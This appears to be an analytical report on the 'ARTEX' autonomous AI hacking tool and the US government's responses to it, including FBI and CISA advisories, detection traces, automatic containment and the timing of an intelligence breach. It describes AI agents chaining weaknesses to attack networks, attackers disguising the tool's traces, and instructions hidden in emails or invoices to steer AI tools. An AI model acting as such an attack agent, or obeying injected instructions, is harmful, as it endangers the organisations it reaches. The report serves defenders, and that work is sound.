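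"Numerous" is vague, however. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that CISA also didn't separate attempts from break-ins. The difference can be large. In the VAPOR PANDA campaign that CrowdStrike described in October, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations but planted malware at only nine. CISA also didn't say which tool attackers used in each incident, so the number of ARTEX cases is unknown.

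CISA holds that these tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit. Most of the evidence from the ARTEX attacks supports this. One possible exception involves Cairn. According to Greig, Amazon said Chinese hackers had allegedly used it to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, while breaking into universities in Asia. If that is right, the hackers used the tool to find a new way in, not just to exploit known ones faster.

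Attackers can also use familiar methods against new victims. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, summarises an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents now cost so little to run that attackers can use them to search a small organisation's custom applications, forgotten web addresses and even archived copies of its website. Roth concludes that organisations should expose to outsiders only what people need for their work.

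CISA's recommendations are similar to the FBI's but more general. They include installing security updates promptly, dividing networks into separate parts and keeping logs where an intruder can't alter them. The alert has no table of methods and no indicators, and it refers readers to the FBI's November advisory for more. It gives updates a prominent place, although many of the weaknesses in the FBI's table could not be fixed by an update. CISA mentions an existing binding directive on which updates to install first, but the alert itself contains no orders.

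The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed to the alert. Greig reports that Canadian officials said they had handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged cloud access in under three hours. This could be a second source for the figure the FBI took from Microsoft. But the wording is so close to Microsoft's that the Canadians may have been describing some of the same attacks.

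### Countershift

According to *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026), the FBI's campaign runs from 30 November to 1 March and involves all 55 of its field offices. It also draws on expertise from CISA and the NSA. *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) sets out the campaign's six steps.

| Step | The problem | What organisations should do |
|---|---|---|
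| Defend at machine speed | Automated tools break into networks faster | Choose in advance who can act in an emergency, check that protection covers every affected system, and cut off hijacked accounts |
| Secure machine identities | Attackers steal the passwords and keys built into software | Know what each key can reach and how to shut it off |
| Secure the software you trust | Attackers hide malicious code in trusted companies' updates | Check updates before installing them and be ready to remove a bad one |
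| Secure and harness SI | Organisations connect AI tools to their data before adding enough controls | Limit what the tools can do and have a person approve important decisions |
| Verify who gets access | Attackers pose as job applicants, employees or vendors | Confirm people's identity before giving them access |
| Operate through disruption | An attack or outage can knock out the systems needed for recovery | Plan how to keep essential services going, and make sure systems are safe before restoring them |

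The second and third steps continue the November advice about cloud keys and suppliers. The last two cover impostors in remote hiring and recovery from ordinary outages, which go well beyond ARTEX. All six are much less technical than the November alert, which makes sense because the campaign is open to small businesses and county governments as well as the largest companies, and a county manager could do little with a list of attack codes.

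Caputo writes that most businesses deal with their local FBI office only after an attack, and that Countershift also aims to give them faster contact with the bureau's cyber teams. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, asked organisations to report an intrusion as soon as they suspect one. *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) quotes his reason: "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others".

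This is a good argument when agents attack many organisations at once, because the first victim's report could help the others while the campaign continues. It holds only if the FBI passes the information on quickly. In its September strategy, the bureau spoke of cutting that delay to hours and then minutes, but the coverage of Countershift gives no target.

Leatherman repeated the three-hour figure in the same video. Otto notes that the announcement didn't say how common such fast intrusions were. Otto also writes that the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the non-profit College Board had been linked to ARTEX. The article doesn't say who linked the Treasury breach to the tool, so that link is weaker than the one to the intelligence system.

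### The FBI's second announcement

On 5 December the FBI told organisations to read the new announcement together with the November advisory. The FBI called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". According to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far.

The bureau added law enforcement to the sectors under attack and dated the campaigns to "at least October 2026". In November it had traced malicious use of ARTEX to at least August. The two dates are compatible, because "at least" leaves room for older cases and the statements describe different sets of attacks. The October date doesn't refer to any particular break-in. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't name the targeted agencies, identify the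 people responsible or announce any arrests.

Although this is a public service announcement, much of it is written for network administrators. It lists 102 internet addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). It also describes signs that distinguish ARTEX from other AI tools. The word "artex" may appear in file names or in the user agent, a label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. The attackers may also create several accounts within seconds.

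A careful attacker can easily remove such signs. The FBI warns that some attackers change the user agent and add friendly words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". A search for "artex" could therefore catch careless users but miss the more dangerous ones, so finding nothing would be poor evidence that a network was safe.

The behaviour the FBI describes is harder to disguise. The attackers' servers held scripts for testing sign-in pages through an automated browser and for trying passwords through proxies, which hide where the traffic comes from. Somebody must have examined those servers, so this is better evidence than the published claims the FBI repeated in its November summary. Some of the files recorded websites refusing access, so a listed address shows that attackers used a server but doesn't show that they broke into anything from it.

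The FBI also changed its emphasis, advising organisations to start with weaknesses that lie on a path to important systems rather than work down a list sorted by severity. This is because AI agents can combine several minor mistakes to gain administrator rights. For instance, a forgotten test page might reveal a password to a storage folder that holds a more powerful key, yet a scanner could rate each mistake as low risk. The FBI recommends automated testing to find such paths, which is what ARTEX's developer said the tool was for.

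### The count of 8,427 consoles

A day before the FBI's second announcement, the press reported a much larger figure for the spread of ARTEX. Researchers at the security company Intezer had found 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the code from GitHub on 8 October. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), the researchers searched records of internet scans by the company Validin, covering 1 June to 24 November. They recognised the consoles by their favicon, the small icon that a browser shows beside a page's title, because every version of ARTEX has the same one.

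The FBI reported over 1,600 consoles visible in early November. Intezer's total includes every address seen in almost six months, even if the console had disappeared long before the end. Half of those addresses stayed reachable for no more than about eight days, and a console that moved to a new address was counted twice. The difference between the two totals therefore does not show that use grew fivefold.

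The figure most comparable to the FBI's is the roughly 4,200 consoles online in the last week of Intezer's data, but it comes from a different scanner and covers a whole week, about three weeks after the FBI's count. ARTEX probably spread during November, but the size of the increase can't be determined from these counts. As with the earlier counts, many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers.

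The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the code's withdrawal on 8 October. Publicity and an easier version are likelier explanations for the growth than the withdrawal. CrowdStrike had made the tool famous on 7 October, and an English translation appeared on GitHub the next day.

The FBI's warning may also have advertised the tool. On 20 November, three days after the Dallas office's post spread on X, people copied the English version on GitHub about once every two minutes. But the number of new consoles apparently stayed within the same weekly range, so the copying had not clearly led more people to run ARTEX by 24 November. Many of the copiers were probably just curious.

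Lists of addresses also go out of date quickly because most consoles are short-lived. The Hacker News cites research by the security company ReversingLabs, which found agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes. The FBI's 102 addresses are therefore more useful for searching old records than for blocking new attacks. An agency that found one of them in its October logs would have good reason to investigate.

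### Automatic containment

Containment means stopping an intruder from getting further. Traditionally, a staff member decides whether an alarm is real and may need permission before shutting anything down. On 5 December the FBI said that core actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, should run automatically. Staff can then review what happened and take further steps.

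The official advice moved towards automatic containment over a few days. CISA told organisations to choose people who could carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", so a person would still have to start them. When introducing Countershift, Leatherman said organisations should decide which protections can take effect automatically. The second FBI announcement went further and said the core protections should. Press accounts of the November advisory's recommendations don't mention automatic containment, so it was probably new to the bureau's advice on ARTEX.

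The reason is that people need time to decide. Roth, whom Zorz quotes, says an alarm can arrive in seconds but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour". That would use up at least a third of the time in any of the intrusions that took under three hours. The decision could easily take longer at night.

Automatic rules can act on false alarms, which are common. An employee who signs in from a hotel abroad may look like a thief and be locked out for the morning. Isolating a hospital's records server by mistake would be much worse. Attackers could also trigger a rule on purpose, using noisy password guessing like Storm-0940's to lock out staff and disrupt an organisation.

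The guidance deals with this risk in several places. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) reports Leatherman's advice to decide beforehand who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. CISA wants organisations to test and rehearse their responses. The FBI tells them to investigate addresses before blocking them, because a cloud provider may since have given an attacker's old address to an innocent customer. The FBI also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. If a computer wrongly revokes one, only that task stops.

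Taken together, this is sensible advice to automate the steps that are easy to undo and keep a person in charge of any step that could stop an essential service. But the FBI's paragraph on automatic containment omits Leatherman's exception. It lists isolating systems among the automatic actions without specifying how certain an organisation should be that an alarm is real before it triggers one. An organisation that read only this paragraph could automate too much.

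The FBI gives nearly the opposite advice for AI tools that read emails, invoices or other outside material. An attacker can hide instructions for the tool in such material, so the bureau says a person must approve any payment or any change to records or system settings. Read literally, this could also rule out automatic containment, since a security program reads outside traffic and changes settings. The FBI presumably meant that containment should follow fixed rules, while AI tools that interpret text should need human approval. Caputo describes the first step of Countershift as using AI to stop fast break-ins, but the step as gHale gives it doesn't require AI. Organisations that use AI for containment would need to ensure that an attacker's text couldn't steer it.

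### Complaints that the guidance was late or too general

Some security specialists welcomed the warnings but thought they should have come sooner. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, as saying, "I think we're late." Thomas wanted the FBI, when it saw the same attack at three companies, to tell a fourth and explain what to look for, what to do first and whom to call.

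The complaint about timing seems fair, especially about CISA, which had already responded to many incidents by the time it published its alert. Thomas spoke before the second FBI announcement, which gave more signs to look for and some first steps. But a public document can't replace the quick, specific warning that Thomas described.

Thomas also gave the example of somebody at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. The official advice to settle this beforehand is right, but a utility with only a few IT staff may have nobody to do it. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens both want the government to pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Eichenbaum still praised Countershift for telling organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to act.

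Roy Katmor, chief executive of Orchid Security, said that "issuing guidance alone won't close the gap" and called for public money for automated defences. His company sells security products and could benefit from such spending, but the point about small organisations doesn't depend on that.

Others defended the guidance. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said the government was doing exactly what it should by acting like a weather station that tells people what is coming and how to protect themselves. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thought CISA was right to stress the basics, because adding AI defences to a badly secured network wouldn't make it safe. Guccione's point is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the advice was too general, since the attackers mostly used familiar methods, but it doesn't address the complaint that the advice came late. The coverage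 mentions no reply from CISA or the FBI.

The specialists also disagreed about staff. Strand told organisations to hire now, while Katmor said they couldn't counter automated attacks just by employing more people. Outside help was already becoming scarce. Greig cites a Reuters report in which incident response firms said they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. New employees take time to find and train, so automating a few simple responses would probably help most organisations sooner.

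Strand added that some organisations may dislike receiving warnings, because afterwards they may have to answer for what they did about them.

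## What the eleven days measure

The FBI issued its advisory on 13 November 2026, and the press first reported the intelligence breach eleven days later, on 24 November. Nobody has said publicly when the attackers got in, so the eleven days don't show how long the agencies had to act on the warning. The break-in could have come three months before the advisory or up to eleven days after it.

Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026), an entry in an online list of AI incidents, describes the breach as "publicly reported 11 days after" the advisory. That is accurate, but a hurried reader could mistake the date of the report for the date of the breach.

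### The known dates

| Date in 2026 | Event | Distance from the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| July | Autumn-27 releases ARTEX | At least 105 days before |
| August, day unknown | Earliest malicious use the FBI mentions | 74 to 104 days before |
| 7 October | CrowdStrike describes the South Korean attacks | 37 days before |
| 8 October | Autumn-27 withdraws the code from GitHub | 36 days before |
| 21 October | Microsoft describes the ConnectWise attack | 23 days before |
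| 13 November | The FBI publishes its advisory | 0 |
| 24 November | The press reports the intelligence breach | 11 days after |
| 5 December | The FBI publishes its second announcement | 22 days after |
| Unpublished | Attackers enter the intelligence system | Unknown |
| Unpublished | The agencies detect them | Unknown, but no more than 11 days after |

The FBI traces malicious use to "at least August" but doesn't give a day. The advisory came 104 days later if the misuse began on 1 August, or 74 days later if it began on 31 August.

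Judging the warning requires knowing how long after the advisory the intrusion occurred. If the attackers got in with ARTEX after its known misuse began, the intrusion occurred between 104 days before the advisory and 11 days after it. The operators therefore had at most 11 days to act on the warning. The intrusion could also have occurred before that range, because the attackers might have entered by some other means and used ARTEX once they were inside.

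The few published hints don't narrow the range much. Inquisitr repeats a claim that would put the attack in late November, but that claim is probably based on the dates of news reports. On 5 December the FBI said that AI-assisted campaigns against government and other sectors dated back to "at least October 2026". Attackers were therefore already targeting government organisations somewhere in the world before the advisory, so an early break-in is plausible. But the date covers all AI attack tools, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the bureau didn't say how many incidents there were. Attackers who started in October could also still have been breaking into new systems in late November.

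CISA's statement that it had responded to numerous incidents by November doesn't help either. It refers to "Federal Civilian Executive Branch" agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators. In its directives, CISA uses the federal label for systems outside the legal exemptions for national security and some intelligence systems, so the incidents it mentioned may not include this breach.

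### If the attackers entered before 13 November

The advisory came too late to keep the intruders out, but it could have helped the agencies find them. The FBI listed traces to search for, such as new credentials on existing applications and unexplained connections to language-model services. A team could have started searching its records the same day.

How far back it could look would depend on how long it kept those records. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the cases that Google's incident response company Mandiant investigated in 2025, describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. On 13 November, 90 days of logs would have reached back to 15 August and covered almost all of ARTEX's known misuse. A team that waited two weeks would have had records only from 29 August onwards.

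The advisory may have led to the discovery, though nobody has said publicly that it prompted the search. The New York Times, as carried in The Straits Times, reported that the agencies had "recently" found the breach and that several federal agencies had recently detected intrusions. The FBI had just told everyone what to look for, which could explain a run of discoveries. The discoveries could also have come close together because the attackers hit several agencies in quick succession, as officials told the Times according to Constantin, or because November's outages led staff to examine their systems more closely.

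The FBI, a supplier or a security company might also have tipped off the agencies privately, before or after the advisory appeared. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, so in nearly half of them the first sign came from outside.

Finding an intruder late can still be worthwhile, depending on what they came for. CrowdStrike's August Threat Hunting Report (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The intruders could have had a copy of a database weeks before anyone read the FBI's alert, if that was all they wanted. But if the system recorded analysts' searches, it would have given them new information every working day, and removing them in mid-November would have stopped that.

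### If they entered after 13 November

The operators would then have had a public warning before the attack, but for less than eleven days, and probably several days less, because the agencies needed time to notice the intruders and deal with them. By 24 November, one of the Times's sources was already calling the issue resolved.

Eleven days is 264 hours, enough time for an attacker using ARTEX to carry out 88 three-hour intrusions one after another. This number only illustrates the scale, since the three-hour figure applies to just some of one group's successful intrusions. The calculation also leaves out attacks on several organisations at once.

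*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that lasted 10 days, about as long as the time between the FBI's warning and the disclosure of the CIA breach. It averaged roughly 80 servers an hour. Attackers can work at that rate only when many machines are poorly protected, and the figure doesn't show how long it would take to breach one well-guarded network.

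The defenders had only six full working days between the Friday when the FBI published the alert and the Tuesday when the news broke. At eight hours a day, that is 48 hours of office time. An intelligence agency presumably has people watching for alarms at night and on weekends, but the people who understand an old application well enough to change its permissions are less likely to be working then.

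Operators could have made some quick repairs within a day, such as revoking a forgotten key or setting an alarm for new credentials, but probably could not have finished a full inventory of their applications. Revoking a leaked key takes minutes, but someone must first know that the key exists. An attack on 14 November would have left time for almost nothing, while one on 22 November would have left time for the quick repairs. Whether those repairs would have helped depends on how the attackers got in, which is also unpublished.

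### CISA's repair deadlines

*BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that CISA issued on 10 June, sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws. The deadline for each flaw depends on whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and whether the exploit gives the attacker total control of the system.

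The answers can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets them all out in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

| Deadline | Combinations | If the clock had started on 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 | 16 November |
| 3 days | 2 | 16 November |
| 14 days | 6 | 27 November |
| 60 days | 3 | 12 January 2027 |
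| Next major upgrade | 2 | No fixed date |

The deadlines are in calendar days. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), from an advisory firm unrelated to the news agency IANS, calls them unusually aggressive and shorter than the deadlines most mature companies set themselves. A three-day deadline that started on Friday 13 November would have run out on Monday, but 11 of the 16 combinations would have required nothing by the time the press reported the breach. So by the government's own standard, eleven days is enough for emergencies but too short for much of the other work.

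CISA also suggests a timeline for the most urgent cases. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency should decide within two hours of a flaw's listing whether the flaw needs emergency treatment. It should save evidence and install critical updates within 24 hours, and report on any intrusion by the end of the third day. An ARTEX attack at the speed Microsoft described could be over within an hour of that first decision. The guidance therefore works best when the flaw is listed before the attack, and the check for intruders is meant for cases where the attack comes first.

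None of these deadlines formally applied to the ARTEX alert, because most of the weaknesses the FBI listed have no catalogue number. The breached system may also have been exempt. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that CISA official Butera encouraged everyone the directives don't cover to follow them as good practice, but it is not public whether this system's operators did so.

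### How fast attackers and defenders move

Security companies publish many figures on the speed of attacks, and they measure different intervals. In the February edition of its Global Threat Report, which is separate from the Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) gave an average "breakout time" for criminals. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* explains this as the time between first getting into a system and moving to other machines on the network.

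| Source and period | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, 2025 | A software maker releases a repair | Attackers exploit the flaw | Minus 7 days on average |
| CrowdStrike, first half of 2026 | Someone publishes code demonstrating a flaw | Attackers exploit the flaw | Within 48 hours in 88% of observed exploitation |
| Microsoft, autumn 2026 | ARTEX users first target an organisation | They gain privileged access | Under 3 hours in some cases |
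| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Criminals enter a system | They move to another machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| Kutscher, 2025 | One criminal group gets in | It hands the access to another group | 22 seconds (median) |
| Kutscher, 2025 | Attackers get in | The victim finds out | 14 days (median) |

The average of minus seven days means attackers typically exploited a flaw a week before its patch existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 63 days for the same measure in 2018. The average covers only exploited flaws, so a few that attackers used in secret for months could lower it considerably. CrowdStrike's 88% also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked. Comparisons with CrowdStrike's earlier years are risky too, because the company used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. It now includes automated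 ones, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes.

These two figures describe a race that begins when a flaw becomes public. They matter less for the ARTEX alert because the FBI didn't reveal a new flaw on 13 November. Attackers had already spent weeks exploiting the weaknesses it listed, so the alert gave them no particular reason to hurry.

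Microsoft's time for ARTEX and CrowdStrike's 29 minutes for an ordinary criminal cover different parts of an attack, so the table also doesn't show that ARTEX is slower. Microsoft timed the attackers from before they got in until they had administrative rights, while CrowdStrike timed only the step from one machine to the next.

Of these figures, the time to detection is the most useful for understanding the intelligence breach. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for 14 days. If attackers had entered on the day of the FBI's alert and stayed hidden that long, the agencies would have found them on 27 November, three days after newspapers reported the breach. For espionage the median was 122 days, which would have delayed detection until the middle of March.

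Those cases predate ARTEX, and a noisy tool should be easier to catch. But Amazon executives told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, that attackers can blend in even though the tools leave recognisable traces. Detection also took time in an earlier AI-run campaign, in which a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets in September 2025. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, writes that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic had an advantage over the operators of a targeted system because it ran the model and could see the attackers' requests.

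A rough calculation also suggests that the break-in came before the advisory. The number of new ARTEX consoles rose sharply after 8 October, 36 days before the advisory and 47 days before the breach became public. If the intruders were equally likely to have entered on any of those 47 days, there is about a three in four chance that they entered before the advisory.

The assumption is crude, and some of the evidence points to a later date. If officials are right that the government break-ins came in quick succession, the attackers may have breached the intelligence system at about the same time as the Agriculture Department, which discovered its own breach between about 16 and 20 November. Entry before the advisory still looks somewhat more likely, because a later entry would have left only a few days for the attackers to get in, for the agencies to find and remove them, and for several people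 to tell reporters.

### Attacks with public dates

That sequence can happen quickly, as it did at ConnectWise. CrowdStrike publicly described ARTEX attacks on 7 October, and Storm-0940 turned to ConnectWise eight days later. The company noticed suspicious activity the same day, and public warnings followed on about 17 October. Roughly ten days passed between CrowdStrike's description and the disclosure, and the attack on ConnectWise didn't begin until eight of them were over.

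Barracuda's case is closer to what people imagine happened at the intelligence agencies. Microsoft published its detailed report on ARTEX on 21 October. Eleven days later, on 1 November, an intruder whose methods matched the tool began using Barracuda's forgotten cloud key. Barracuda publicly described the break-in on 11 November, ten days after that.

Barracuda sells security products and had more reason than most to follow the news about ARTEX. Yet it evidently did not find and remove one old credential stored by a supplier, despite having a good public warning for eleven days. It isn't known whether anyone there looked for such credentials after reading Microsoft's report. But if the intelligence system was breached in the same way, a few days' notice from the FBI might not have prevented that either.

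The two cases also show that the time from warning to disclosure means little by itself. Counted from CrowdStrike's report, it was about 10 days for ConnectWise, 35 for Barracuda and 48 for the intelligence agencies. It depends partly on when the attackers attacked and partly on when the victim found them and decided to disclose the breach.

One warning can also reach some victims too late and others in time. In 2025, hackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organisation. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups were using the flaw before Microsoft released repairs in late July, and three more began afterwards. Organisations attacked by the later groups could have kept them out by installing the repair promptly, but those the early groups had already entered could only install it and search for intruders. According to its announcement,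 CISA's June directive now requires agencies to check, for certain flaws, whether an attacker got in before the repair (CISA, 2026).

### Whether the FBI warned too late

The FBI published its alert 37 days after CrowdStrike's account of the South Korean attacks and 23 days after Microsoft's report. Most of the alert came from research like theirs, so the FBI could have published much of it in October. It could have issued a one-page notice on 22 October that named ARTEX and advised organisations to check their applications for new credentials, relying almost entirely on public evidence. That would have been 33 days before the news of the intelligence breach, more than twice the time allowed by one of CISA's 14-day deadlines.

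The usual defence of a slower alert is that the government has to check its facts. Organisations may shut down services because of an FBI warning, and a false warning would cost them money and make them less likely to act on the next one. The bureau may also need a victim's permission to describe an attack, or want to avoid revealing to the attackers what investigators know. These are good reasons for delay when an alert contains new evidence.

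They are less convincing for a compilation of published reports. The FBI's treatment of the ConnectWise figure supports both sides. Within a week, the bureau very likely had to correct its claim about access to 2,250 tenants. Checking was clearly necessary, but three weeks of it hadn't caught the error. The correction also suggests that the bureau could have published a short notice early and improved it later.

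Another reply is that the recommended defences were already standard, so nobody needed to wait for the FBI before starting on them. CISA took much the same view of AI attack tools in general on 30 November. In its June directive, it had already warned that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" and ordered civilian agencies to identify and tag every system that outsiders could reach. The FBI's advice to list internet-facing applications came 156 days after that directive. An agency that had done this work over the summer would have had much less left to do in November.

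This is a fair answer to anyone who blames a breach on the date of the alert, but a weaker defence of the date itself. Organisations routinely neglect standard precautions, often because something else seems more urgent. A warning about a specific tool already hurting similar organisations gives a security team a reason to ask for money and staff. The alert would have been just as useful for that purpose in October, when there would have been fewer victims. The traces it listed were also new to many readers, even though the defences were old.

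Lee, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thinks faster alerts would not address the real problem. Writing after a congressional hearing on the campaign that used Claude, Lee called information sharing "a human coordination solution to a problem that no longer operates at human speed". Lee wants defenders to have AI systems that detect and stop attacks by themselves, along with legal protection for using them. The article puts AI-driven attacks at 47 times human speed. That figure is deliberately well below the 120 to 158 times that SANS had calculated, and it shouldn't be read as a measurement of attacks on real victims.

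Lee is right that no bulletin can stop an intrusion already under way, but an alert can prompt people to remove a weakness before the agents find it. If Barracuda had retired the key in October, no attacker could have used it, however fast. A few more weeks of notice would have helped a great deal with that kind of prevention, so the delay between Microsoft's report and the FBI's alert deserves criticism.

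The criticism applies to the public alert. If the FBI privately warned the CIA, ODNI or NGA about ARTEX in October, those agencies knew about it well before 13 November, and the date of the public alert is weak evidence of how late they were told.
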